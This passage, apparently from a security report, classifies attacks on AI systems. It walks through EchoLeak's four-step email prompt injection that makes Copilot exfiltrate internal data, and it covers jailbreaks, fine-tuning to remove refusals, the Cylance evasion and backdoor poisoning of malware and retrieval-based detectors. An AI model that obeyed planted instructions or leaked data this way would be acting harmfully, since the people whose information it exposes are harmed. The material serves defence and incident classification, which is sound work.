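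The effect of an attack can depend on the system's design. If a malware scanner has a time limit and passes any file it hasn't finished checking, a file that takes too long to analyse will get through, so the attack breaks integrity as well as availability. An attacker can also cause the delay indirectly, by planting an instruction that gives the model a time-consuming task before it answers. The mechanism is then prompt injection, but the effect is still a loss of availability.

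### Breaking the rules of use

NIST classifies attempts to make a model break its usage rules as "misuse", a class it called "abuse" until 2025. Apostol Vassilev, who co-wrote the taxonomy, told SC Media that the new name was meant to cover a wider range of exploits and to match other standards. The class includes jailbreaks, some data poisoning and "fine-tuning circumvention", in which someone trains a model further until it stops refusing forbidden requests.

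The usual measure of a jailbreak's success is the share of forbidden requests that the model answers. That measure depends on what the provider forbids, so the same prompt may be a jailbreak on one service and ordinary use on another.

Fine-tuning circumvention is better classified as misuse when someone does it to their own copy of an openly published model. It changes the model's parameters, which would normally make it poisoning, but it doesn't corrupt anyone else's copy. If that person then passes off the altered copy as the original, the people who download it are victims of model poisoning.

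### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, told Microsoft about a flaw in it that they named EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and both sides published details on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe an attacker who wants a company's internal information but cannot log in or query Copilot. All this attacker can do is send an email. The attack then has four steps:

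1. The email reaches an employee's inbox. It contains instructions written to look like ordinary business text.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material.
3. The instructions lead Copilot to put some of the internal material into its answer, in a form that triggers an automatic web request.
4. The request carries the material to a server that the attacker can read.

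This is a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or follow a link. It works only if the employee asks Copilot something that brings up the email.

The attack enters through an untrusted email at the deployment stage. Its mechanism is indirect prompt injection combined with a route by which data could leave. It mainly threatens confidentiality. Microsoft reported no known exploitation, so the record should list the disclosure as possible, not actual.

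None of the three old classes describes this attack well. It wasn't poisoning, because the attacker didn't change what the model had learned. It resembles evasion, because the email altered the model's input and led to an output the employee hadn't asked for, but the wrong answer was only a means of getting secrets. It also resembles extraction, because the attacker would have obtained those secrets from an output, but they were the company's current files rather than the model or its training data.

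Even the official assessments differ on what the attack compromised. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public vulnerability record, shows that Microsoft rated the loss of confidentiality high, the loss of integrity low and the overall severity 9.3 out of 10. NIST's vulnerability database rated the loss of integrity as none and the severity as 7.5. The two also disagreed about whether the damage reached beyond the vulnerable component. Microsoft's integrity rating seems the better one if integrity includes a model's outputs, since the attacker controlled part of Copilot's answer, but NIST's fits if integrity covers only stored information, which the attack did not alter.

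The type of weakness has also changed, from "command injection" in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an earlier copy of the record, to the broader category "injection" in the current record.

Ravia (2025), in the discoverers' report *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, proposes the new name "LLM Scope Violation" for the technique and expects it to appear in other assistants that retrieve documents. Willison, in a post with the same title, considers it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He attributes them all to systems that combine private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

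Willison's description is more useful to a defender, because removing any one of the three conditions stops this kind of leak. An earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, also supports his description. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how a malicious email could make the assistant collect information from the inbox and put it into a link. The user had to click that link, so EchoLeak was new mainly because it needed no click.

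A similar case shows why the record should include how data leaves the system. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares EchoLeak with ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. Both attacks began with a malicious email and put private data at risk. But in ShadowLeak the outgoing request came from the agent's servers, so the victim's browser and company computers might hold no trace of it. Investigators who knew only that both were prompt injections could easily search the wrong logs.

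### Stretching the old classes or adding new ones

One way to classify such cases is to broaden the old classes, treating prompt injection as evasion and any leak through a model as extraction. This keeps the list short and makes new incidents comparable with two decades of research. The old security properties still work too, as *Trust No AI* sorts prompt injections by confidentiality, integrity and availability without needing a fourth property. But a tester who relies on a broadened class may choose the wrong test. For EchoLeak, they may look for memorised training data if it is filed under extraction, or measure robustness to small changes if it is filed under evasion.

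The other response is to add classes for generative models and agents, as Vassilev and colleagues do. This draws attention to mechanisms that older systems didn't have, but a technique that serves several goals, such as prompt injection, appears in their index under each one. Names also multiply quickly if everyone who discovers a technique coins a new one.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things, since the new names mostly describe mechanisms and the old properties describe effects. An ordered label keeps both:

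| Attack | Entry point | Mechanism | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Training, then a road sign | Learned trigger | Integrity |
| Poisoned retrieval document | Document collection | Planted instruction or false statement | Usually integrity |
| Poisoned agent memory | Saved notes | Planted instruction or false statement, read in a later session | Any property |
| Energy-latency attack | Query | Input that is costly to process | Availability |
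| Jailbreak | User's own prompt | Getting past refusals | Misuse |
| EchoLeak | Incoming email | Indirect prompt injection | Confidentiality |

Responders use the entry point to decide what to block or clean up, engineers use the mechanism to decide what to repair and retest, and the effect indicates who may need to be told. The term "prompt injection" alone identifies only the mechanism. The label also works when some facts are missing. On the first day of an investigation, a company may know that data leaked but not how, and it can leave the other fields blank instead of guessing a class.

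A label with several fields doesn't remove disagreement. Microsoft and NIST would still have differed over EchoLeak's effect on integrity, but only in one field. A longer label also takes more work, and it helps with statistics only if organisations use the same words in each field. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the subjects discussed at a NIST workshop in May 2026 included consistent terms for classifying incidents.

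### Why no fixed set of safeguards is enough

The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts. A better filter might have caught it, but Vassilev (2026) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no fixed filter can catch every injected prompt. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

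The proof concerns a checker, meaning any program that confirms a statement when given a valid proof of it. The statement in question is about a prompt x that a policy forbids:

"every program that outputs x is longer than n bits"

There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. So the statement must be true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

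Suppose the checker could confirm, for some forbidden prompt, that no program shorter than n bits can output it. Someone could then write a program that tries every forbidden prompt with every possible proof, in order of length, until the checker confirms a case, and then outputs that prompt. This program needs a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to store n. With 10,000 bits of fixed code and n = 1,000,000, it would be about 10,020 bits long, yet it would output a prompt that supposedly no program under a million bits can output. This is a contradiction, so for large n the checker can never confirm the statement, even where it is true.

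This version assumes prompts of any length and unlimited computing power. Vassilev gives a second version for real models, which accept only a limited amount of text. The second version is less convincing as pure logic, because in one branch of the proof the statement is false, so the checker misses no truth by failing to confirm it. With finitely many possible prompts, a complete list of forbidden ones also exists in principle. In practice nobody could compile it, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of just 1,000 tokens.

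Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. That goes further than the theorem. The theorem shows that a checker cannot confirm certain facts about program length, whereas a filter has to detect whether a prompt is harmful. A filter that rejected every prompt would be useless, but no prompt could evade it.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) states this trade-off more directly for guardrails that decide which programs an agent may run. It proves that no such guardrail can block every dangerous program while allowing every harmless one, and that no finite blacklist can block every dangerous program. A guardrail can still be safe if it also blocks some harmless programs. As practical evidence for his conclusion, Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on agents had near-perfect success rates.

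In June 2026 NIST used the result to argue against securing an AI system once and then leaving it alone. It recommends that organisations keep searching for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against each one they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. An updated set of guardrails is still finite, so the theorem still applies. But the proof doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that works, and each update forces them to look for another. Vassilev aims to make that search cost more than attackers can afford. The advice rests on this economic argument and would be sound even without the theorem.

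Following it may be difficult. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems* describes NIST's March 2026 findings that monitoring of deployed AI was fragmented, with no widely accepted standards for the tools and too few specialists. The report on the May workshop adds that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and logins may miss prompt injection entirely. In a case like EchoLeak, a company would also need a record of what the assistant had read before it answered.

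## Assessing an AI system that is itself a cyber defence

A company worried about attacks like EchoLeak may buy an AI tool to detect them. The company then has another model to protect, and attackers have a reason to target that model first. NIST's Cyber AI Profile covers such tools under both Secure and Defend.

### Why AI defences face all three classes

Malware detectors learn partly from data that attackers can supply. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) reports that security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files for training. They often get these from threat feeds, public sharing services where an attacker can choose the files but not the labels. The spam filter SpamBayes had the same weakness with email.

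The detectors also classify inputs that attackers write. Nearly every malicious file that reaches a malware detector comes from someone who wants it to evade detection, whereas a model that reads X-rays may never receive an adversarial image.

A detector's verdicts also reveal some of its rules. A spammer can open an email account that a filter protects and see which messages arrive. NIST (2025) reports that researchers got past the email filter of the security company Proofpoint by training a model to imitate it and using what they learned against the real filter. They used extraction to achieve evasion, and NIST says this led to no attacks outside research.

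### The altered file still has to work

A malware detector usually judges a program file from a list of numbers, called features, such as the file's size or how many web addresses it contains. Software measures these features and gives them to the model. Researchers call the possible lists the feature space and the real files the problem space.

Finding a list of numbers that the model would classify as harmless is a mathematical problem. The attacker then has to build a program that produces those numbers and still does its job, and such a program may not exist. Malware that receives commands from a web address can't remove the address to look harmless. Other features change together. For example, adding a section to a file also makes the file larger.

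Severi and colleagues showed how much this matters using EMBER, a public dataset that describes each Windows program with 2,351 features. Most were scrambled summaries of things like the text in a file, which are very hard to set to a chosen value by editing the file. Excluding these left 35 features, and removing those that depended on several others left 17 that a general-purpose tool could alter.

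The earlier linear detector shows the effect of such limits. It had 1,000 features with weights of 0.05 or −0.05, and moving every feature by 0.01 shifted the score by 0.5. An attacker who can alter only ten features has to move each of them by 1, its full range, to get the same shift. If the attacker can only increase features, and this helps with just five of the ten, the largest possible shift is 0.25, so a malicious file that scores 0.4 above the threshold would still be caught.

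People don't look at a program file the way they look at a photograph, so the attacker doesn't need to keep the changes small. But the changed program must still run and do what its author wants.

A robustness figure that evaluators calculate from features alone can be too low or too high. It may count impossible files as successful attacks, and it may leave out an attack that makes a large addition to a file without stopping it working, because the change exceeds the distance limit. NIST cites two studies of network defences in which methods from image research produced examples that could not exist as real traffic. A buyer should ask whether the evaluators built the altered files and ran them.

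### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019 two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a company in Sydney, disclosed a way to bypass CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that relied on a neural network. They found that its model gave far too much weight to certain text. Adding this text to a malicious file was often enough to make the model classify it as safe. The malware's own code stayed the same, so there was little risk that the change would stop it working.

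TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes the researchers as saying the bypass worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) puts the reported success rate at about 85%, and at 50% in Cylance's own tests. Even at 50%, an attacker with a few malicious programs would soon have found one that evaded detection.

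The researchers called the bypass universal. Cylance's owner, BlackBerry (2019), disputed this, saying the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The two sides were partly describing different things. The same list of text worked on many unrelated malicious files, which is roughly what "universal" means in research on images. But the product also had other protections, such as memory defence, that fooling the model did not necessarily defeat.

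Cylance issued a fix within three days. It added tampering checks to the feature extraction software, changed the model to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company said it had fully fixed the vulnerability.

The CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, was less confident. It thought the fix should stop this particular text from working, but attackers could almost certainly still exploit the remaining features. It based this judgement on similar neural networks that recognise faces and road scenes, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence about files. It recommended keeping older methods, such as signatures and hand-written rules, alongside machine learning.

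This was evasion, and the fix dealt with one set of inputs. Nobody could say how many others remained.

### Poisoned malware classifiers

Severi and colleagues tested whether clean-label poisoning through a threat feed could plant a backdoor in a malware detector. The attacker adds a trigger pattern to harmless programs that go into the feed, and later adds the same pattern to malware.

The training set had 600,000 programs, half of them malicious, and the researchers added the pattern to 6,000 harmless ones, or 1% of the set. They first assumed an attacker who could alter any feature. With a pattern of eight features, the share of test malware that one type of detector caught fell from 100% to less than 3% once the malware carried the pattern. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

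A more realistic attacker did less damage. When the attacker could change only the 17 editable features and learn about the model only through queries, the detector still caught 44.6% of the marked malware.

They also ran real files in a sandbox, an isolated computer for watching what programs do. All the harmless programs they managed to alter kept their harmless label, but only 61–66% of the altered malware still worked. They could not add the pattern to some other files, mostly because those files were already too large. Overall, the researchers estimated that an attacker could use up to 75% of the harmless programs and 47% of the malware, which is enough for an attacker who can choose which malware to send.

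The attacker also has to choose between a strong attack and a hidden one. The researchers tried an anomaly detector that removes unusual files before training, with these results for the same type of malware detector:

| Pattern, using the 17 editable features | Marked malware caught, no filtering | Poisoned files removed, of 6,000 | Harmless files removed | Marked malware caught after filtering |
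|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for strength | 55.8% | 6,000 | 11,480 | 99.2% |
| Chosen to resemble ordinary software | 83.2% | 204 | 8,927 | 83.7% |

Filtering defeated the strong attack but did almost nothing against the hidden one, which still got about one marked file in six past the detector. Filtering worked only after the researchers had narrowed the data to the 32 most important features. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) studies the same trade-off between strength and concealment by varying the values in the pattern, and still treats threat feeds as a route for the attack.

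It is hard to say how large a real attack would have to be. If success depends on the share of the data that is poisoned, poisoning 1% of 100 million files would take a million submissions, which someone would probably notice. If it depends more on the number of poisoned files, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, a few thousand might be enough. Severi and colleagues did not test which matters more. They also assumed that the attacker knew which features the detector used.

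### What real phishers did

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers use simple tactics against machine learning, and that companies have therefore given little priority to the defences researchers develop. One of its case studies is a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake web pages that collect passwords). The detector analyses a page's appearance and sends uncertain cases to human analysts.

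NIST reports that the researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such uncertain samples. The attackers had used techniques such as cropping, masking or blurring images, and there was no sign that they had used optimisation to find the best change.

This does not establish a rate of 100 in 4,600. In their conference slides, Apruzzese and colleagues give a different total, about 9,000 uncertain samples in July 2022. They say that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data, and that they examined a small subset of the rest. The pages they did not examine may include more adversarial ones. The sample also leaves out every page that the detector confidently passed, which is where the most successful attacks would be. The researchers therefore end their slides by saying that they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

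In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so the number of queries is a poor measure of how much work an attack takes.

Someone testing a detector should therefore try easy, well-known tricks before mathematical attacks. A detector that resists gradient attacks is still easy to evade if a blurred logo fools it. Mathematical tests are still useful because attackers choose whatever method is easiest, and that can change once the simple tricks stop working or better tools become available.

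### Attacks on an AI analyst

Some newer defences use a language model to classify network traffic and explain the result. Apurba, Hasan and colleagues built one that gives the model the new traffic along with the five most similar records from a collection of 2,000 labelled examples (*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, 2026).

They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

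F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They calculated this for each of ten categories of traffic and averaged the results, so that rare attacks counted as much as common traffic. Accuracy would have been a poor measure because 97.47% of the traffic in the full dataset is harmless.

The researchers then added records of attacks with the label "benign". Each record still resembled the attack it came from, so the system tended to retrieve it when a similar attack occurred. They also tested a defence that moves suspicious records down the list:

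| False records added, as a share of the collection | F1 without the defence | F1 with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

At 30%, Apurba and colleagues report that the defended system recovers 57% of its original performance, but the undefended system keeps 62% (0.167/0.270). The defence therefore lowered performance, which is why a recovery figure needs to be compared with the result of using no defence. The researchers acknowledge that moving records down the list can push out useful ones.

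Adding only one or two false records did not change the score, probably because the surrounding genuine records outweighed them. This is reassuring about general damage but less so about a targeted attack. An attacker interested in a single intrusion could try to place several false records close to it, and the average over 499 test cases would barely change.

In the prompt injection test, an instruction inserted into one retrieved record changed the verdict in 0.6–2.4% of cases when the model also saw four clean records, and in 35–55% when it saw only the altered one. The defence could not help in the second case because there were no other records to move the altered one below. Retrieving more records gives some protection, but an attacker who can alter one may be able to alter all five.

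By the test in the previous section, both are attacks on a resource at deployment, even though the paper calls the first "poisoning".

The system also performed poorly before anyone attacked it, scoring 0.270, while XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method, scored 0.678 on the same test cases. The researchers recommend using the system alongside a conventional detector, mainly for its explanations. The percentages come from one small language model and one dataset, so they are a poor guide to how a stronger commercial product would perform.

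### Trust or reliance?

Taddeo and colleagues call trust in AI for cybersecurity a double-edged sword. AI can help systems withstand attacks, respond to them faster and detect threats, but it also gives attackers something new to take control of. An attacker who has planted a backdoor in a company's threat detector can use it to hide a later break-in.

Their argument is that trusting another party to do a task unsupervised is reasonable only if one can judge how likely it is to do the task properly. People usually judge this from past behaviour, but an AI defence's record is poor evidence because a backdoor may not have been triggered yet, and success against past attacks doesn't show how the model will cope with a new one. Testing can't solve this, because there are far too many possible inputs.

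They conclude that people should rely on AI defences without trusting them. Relying on a system means delegating the task but keeping some control over how the system carries it out, including the power to stop it. Companies already treat employees much like this. A dishonest accountant may have a spotless record too, so companies usually keep employing accountants but require a second signature.

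Taddeo and colleagues propose three measures. All three are useful, but each has a gap.

The first is in-house development, in which the supplier designs and trains the model itself and collects, checks and stores the data. This closes off many attacks that go through cloud services. But security companies use threat feeds because no company can easily collect enough varied software on its own. A more practical version might be to keep a smaller set of trusted files for testing what the model learned from the feeds.

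The second is adversarial training, with standards for how sophisticated the simulated attacks must be. For malware, those attacks should also produce working files, or the model may learn to resist attacks that could not occur in practice.

The third is constant monitoring against a clone, a copy of the system that runs in a controlled environment and is regularly tested with simulated attacks. If the deployed system starts to behave differently from the clone, the operator gets an alert. This should work well against someone who tampers with the deployed model or poisons it while it keeps learning. It is much weaker against a backdoor from the original training, because the clone has the same backdoor, and against evasion, because both copies would make the same mistake. The simulated attacks might reveal such flaws, but only if they include the right trigger or disguise.

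The measures are also expensive. Taddeo and colleagues accept that smaller companies may adopt them only in part, but want them adopted in full for national security and defence.

*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (Pupillo, Fantin and colleagues, 2021), a report by a task force at the Brussels think tank Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), supports the same position. It recommends that standards for AI in cybersecurity aim at reliability instead of trustworthiness, although the European Commission had made "trustworthy AI" its motto. Taddeo wrote the section that argues for this, so the report isn't independent support. The disagreement with the Commission is also partly about words, since people can call a system trustworthy and still supervise it.

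The task force relaxed the third measure by accepting occasional checks against the clone instead of constant monitoring. It also identified two weaknesses of human control. One is the "half-automation problem", in which people who supervise a mostly automatic system start to treat it as fully automatic and stop paying attention. The other is that analysts who leave all detection to AI may lose the skill to do it themselves. Requiring a human to approve every decision may therefore provide little control.

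### Defence at machine speed

The obvious objection to human review is that people are too slow. Taddeo and colleagues themselves cite a Microsoft study in which 60% of attacks in 2018 lasted less than an hour, and Pupillo and colleagues concede that adding a human to an automatic response inevitably slows it. Volume is also a problem, since the malware detector from the first section flags 1,989 files a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 166 hours, a full day's work for 21 people.

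This is a good argument for delegation, which Taddeo and colleagues say "can and should still occur". The argument does rule out requiring approval in advance for every action, but people can also keep control by limiting what the system may do by itself and having a quick way to reverse it. Quarantining a suspicious file for an hour does little harm if the file turns out to be harmless, so a machine can reasonably do it at once. The same isn't true of wiping a server, or of striking back at the apparent attacker, which the task force warns could escalate into physical conflict.

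Attackers can also exploit fast automatic action. If a defence automatically blocks whatever looks malicious, an attacker who can make a customer's traffic look malicious can quickly get that customer blocked. Smith and Ingram recommend limiting all automation in agentic systems, which seems right for actions that are hard to undo but too strict for a brief quarantine.

### An order for the assessment

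The assessment should begin with the data sources, because a backdoored model can pass every later test. The assessor needs to know who can add to the training data, who decides the labels, and whether the system keeps learning after deployment. The same questions apply to any documents or past cases the system looks up. For each source, the answers should include a number, such as how many files one outsider could submit in a month without anyone noticing.

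The assessor should next follow a file or message from its arrival to the model and note every part that an outsider can write, including text that a language model will read. Tests should use altered inputs that still work as attacks, starting with simple tricks such as added text or cropped images. The assessor should report the detection rate on those inputs at the usual false positive rate.

The assessor should then find out who can see the system's verdicts and what they can learn from them. If anyone can buy the product and run it on their own computer, an attacker can experiment in private, and limits on queries may not help. An online service can reveal less. The slides by Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which combines several layers, some without machine learning, and doesn't give its verdict immediately. A spammer whose message disappears can't easily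 tell which layer caught it or why. Delay is a bigger problem in malware detection, where a user is waiting to open the file.

A second malware detector helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first's. If two detectors each miss 10% of malware and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% gets past both. But if both were trained on the same poisoned feed, malware containing the attacker's trigger may get past both every time. A signature list, a hand-written rule or a record of what programs do on a computer is therefore a better second check than another model with the same training data.

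Last, the assessor should ask what happens when the AI is wrong. If it misses an attack, the damage depends on what the intruder can reach and whether someone can reconstruct what happened from the logs. If it raises a false alarm, the damage depends on how quickly a person can release the blocked file or restore the connection. The operator should also keep an earlier version of the model to go back to. An occasional exercise with the AI switched off would show whether the analysts can still manage.

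## Translating a classification between standards, catalogues and law

Different readers of a security finding use different classification schemes. A security team may want a MITRE catalogue number, a customer may ask for NIST's term, and a European regulator will look for the wording of a statute. Following one example through each scheme shows how much of a finding's meaning is kept in translation.

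Suppose a lender runs an online model that brokers use to score how likely a loan applicant is to repay. A competitor opens a broker's account, submits 5,000 invented applicants and trains its own model on the scores. The copy makes the same decision as the original on 97% of new applicants. This is model extraction, and the lender has lost the confidentiality of its model.

### NIST's taxonomy from 2019 to 2026

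NIST's first attempt was a draft written with MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) divided the subject into attacks, defences and consequences. It used the term "oracle" for attacks that collect a model's answers to learn about the model, and divided them into extraction, inversion and membership inference. The lender's case would have been an oracle attack of the extraction kind, with a confidentiality violation as its consequence.

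The NIST draft classified consequences separately because the damage also depends on the defences and may not be what the attacker intended. If the 5,000 queries had overloaded the lender's service, the draft would have classified that as a loss of availability, even though the competitor only wanted a copy. NIST never finalised the draft and withdrew it in March 2023, when a successor appeared.

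That successor was the January 2024 edition, although its document number ends in "2023". Vassilev and colleagues classified attacks by the attacker's goal instead of by consequence, and discussed defences alongside each attack. They dropped "oracle" as a category. They also separated predictive from generative systems and added prompt injection, energy-latency attacks and a category called "abuse" for generative systems.

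The same edition reversed the relationship between privacy and confidentiality. In the 2019 draft, a privacy violation was a kind of confidentiality violation in which an attacker obtained personal information. Since 2024, "privacy" has been the main category, and extracting a model is one kind of privacy attack. The lender's case is therefore a "privacy compromise", even though the applicants were invented. There may be nobody to notify unless the copied model also reveals something about the real borrowers in the training data.

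The March 2025 edition renamed "abuse" as "misuse" and added a section on agents. It dropped the separate section on model files that run hidden code when loaded, a problem closer to a conventional software flaw. It also changed the definition of an availability attack. The 2024 edition defined such an attack on a predictive system as an indiscriminate attempt to break down the model's performance. In 2025 Vassilev and colleagues defined it as disrupting other people's timely and reliable access to the system, which is closer to the definition of availability in US law. Poisoning that makes a model useless still counts, but it fits the older wording better.

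The most useful addition for record-keeping was an index that gives attacks numbered identifiers. Vassilev (2025), in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a set of slides, explains that the numbers let people refer to attacks precisely and let companies build products that check compliance. The lender's case is NISTAML.031. "AML" stands for adversarial machine learning, "03" is the category and the final "1" is the attack:

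| Category | Identifier | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Availability violations | NISTAML.01 | Energy-latency attack (.014) |
| Integrity violations | NISTAML.02 | Evasion (.022), targeted poisoning (.024) |
| Privacy compromises | NISTAML.03 | Model extraction (.031), membership inference (.033) |
| Misuse violations | NISTAML.04 | Prompt injection (.018) |
| Supply chain attacks | NISTAML.05 | Model poisoning (.051) |

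The last category differs from the others because it describes how an attack arrives rather than what the attacker wants. The numbers are also an unreliable guide to the attacker's goal. Prompt injection's number begins with "01", for availability, but the index also lists it under integrity, privacy and misuse. Clean-label poisoning is .012 whether it breaks availability or integrity. Software that infers the attacker's goal from the first two digits will therefore misclassify some incidents, so it is safer to record the category and the attack separately.

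The index lists model extraction only for predictive systems, although NIST includes it in the chart of attacks on generative systems and states in the text that it applies to them. As a result, copying a credit-scoring model is covered, but copying a chatbot has no entry in the generative half of the index. NIST has also acknowledged an error on the index's first page and may correct it in a later revision.

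NIST's draft of 9 November 2026, open for comment until 18 December, moves the taxonomy to a new series as Special Publication 2400-102. Hamin's page for the draft calls the earlier AI 100-2 series "historical". The draft has two indexes, one for attacks on AI in general and a new one for attacks on agents, and NIST intends both for precise references. The text may change after the comments, so organisations should cite the 2025 identifiers for now. They should always state the edition, because a record labelled only "NIST: abuse" or "NIST: oracle attack" will confuse anyone who looks it up in the current text.

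### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. It borrows its structure of tactics and techniques from ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one step, such as getting access to a model, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS case studies describe whole attacks as sequences of techniques. Some come from real incidents and others from researchers' demonstrations.

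The lender's case therefore gets several entries instead of one:

1. The competitor gets access to the model through its public interface (AML.T0040).
2. It uses the answers to train a copy (AML.T0024.002).
3. The lender suffers the theft of intellectual property (AML.T0048.004).

In an ATLAS identifier, the digits after the second full stop mark a narrower version of a technique. Copying a model is one version of AML.T0024, which MITRE D3FEND's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* describes as taking private information through a model's query interface. Membership inference and model inversion belong to the same technique, so ATLAS groups these attacks by the channel the information leaves through, while NIST groups them by what the attacker wants. The two groupings mostly match, except when someone steals a model through another channel.

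For example, a thief with a stolen password could download the lender's model. NIST's taxonomy leaves such attacks to conventional cybersecurity. ATLAS covers them, and MITRE D3FEND's *AI Intellectual Property Theft* describes the same harm whether the thief downloads the model or trains a copy through its public interface. The first two steps in the list would change, because the thief wouldn't use the public interface or train a copy. Researchers have also recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic signals a computer gives off. Vassilev and colleagues discuss this under model extraction, but it doesn't fit ATLAS's entry, because nobody sends the model any queries.

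Even for attacks through queries, the definitions differ slightly. MITRE D3FEND's *Extract AI Model* describes collecting a model's answers and using them as labels to train a copy, as the competitor did. NIST's definition refers to extracting information about the model's architecture and parameters. If the lender's model were a logistic regression, the competitor could have calculated its parameters from a few dozen exact scores without training a copy, which would match NIST's definition more closely than MITRE's. Most analysts would sensibly use both labels in either case, but they should also record which method the attacker used, because rounding the scores hinders calculating the parameters more than it hinders training a copy.

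A sequence can also include later attacks. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Model Inference API Access* notes that attackers can use a model's interface to prepare and test other attacks. If the competitor's copy leaked, a fraudster could use it to find out which false answers would get a loan approved, and then submit them to the lender. ATLAS would add a step for evasion. In NIST's index, the evasion would be a second finding, .022, and the numbers would not connect it to the first.

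ATLAS changes much faster than NIST's taxonomy. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in the September 2025 release. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project with 16 companies has contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, many of them about agents and language models. MITRE now publishes a release every month. An incident record that cites an ATLAS technique should therefore include the release as well as the technique number, and a comparison of incidents over time has to allow for techniques that ATLAS didn't yet list in earlier years.

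Since September 2025, each technique has also had a maturity level showing how strong the evidence for it is. The lowest level, "feasible", means that the technique has worked in research. Higher levels are for techniques shown to work on realistic systems or used by real attackers. The levels help a defender with limited time decide what to deal with first, but attackers may already be using a technique that nobody has seen in a real attack, because some techniques are hard to detect, as copying a model often is.

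### OWASP's lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit best known for its "top ten" lists of security risks. The lists help developers decide what to fix first, so they are short and ranked, and they mix attacks with design mistakes. The 2025 list for applications built on language models starts with prompt injection. It also includes "excessive agency", the design mistake of giving a model more power to act than it needs, which can cause harm even without an attacker.

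A separate list for agents, published in December 2025, starts with "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker redirects an agent's goal. Other entries cover tool misuse and memory poisoning. The list suits an assistant that reads email and makes payments, but little of it applies to the lender's model, which only returns a number.

OWASP's list for language models used to have an entry called "model theft". The 2025 edition merged it into the tenth entry, "unbounded consumption", which covers applications that let users make too many requests or requests that use too much computation. The merger makes some sense because limiting use helps against both problems. But a flood of demanding requests slows the service for everyone, while someone copying a model may send queries that take little computation and go unnoticed. A team given only the label "LLM10" may look for an overloaded server and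 miss the copying.

This label also can't be translated back, because an incident filed under LLM10 could be NIST's .014, an energy-latency attack on availability, or its .031, an attack on confidentiality. Strictly speaking, the label doesn't apply to the lender, since its model isn't a language model. OWASP's older draft list for machine learning, from 2023, has a better match in "model theft" (ML05), though that entry also covers breaking in and taking the parameters.

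*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's lists each cover only part of the field, and proposes a single framework that also includes harmful content and problems among groups of agents. The lender's case supports this argument to some extent. But the existing schemes differ partly because they have different users. A framework that covers everything would be too long to serve as a developer's list of ten priorities, and it would add another scheme to translate into.

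### Microsoft's failure modes

Microsoft's *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), written with researchers at Harvard, lists 11 intentional failures, caused by an attacker, and 6 unintentional ones, in which a system works as designed but produces an unsafe result. The lender's case is "model stealing", one of the intentional failures.

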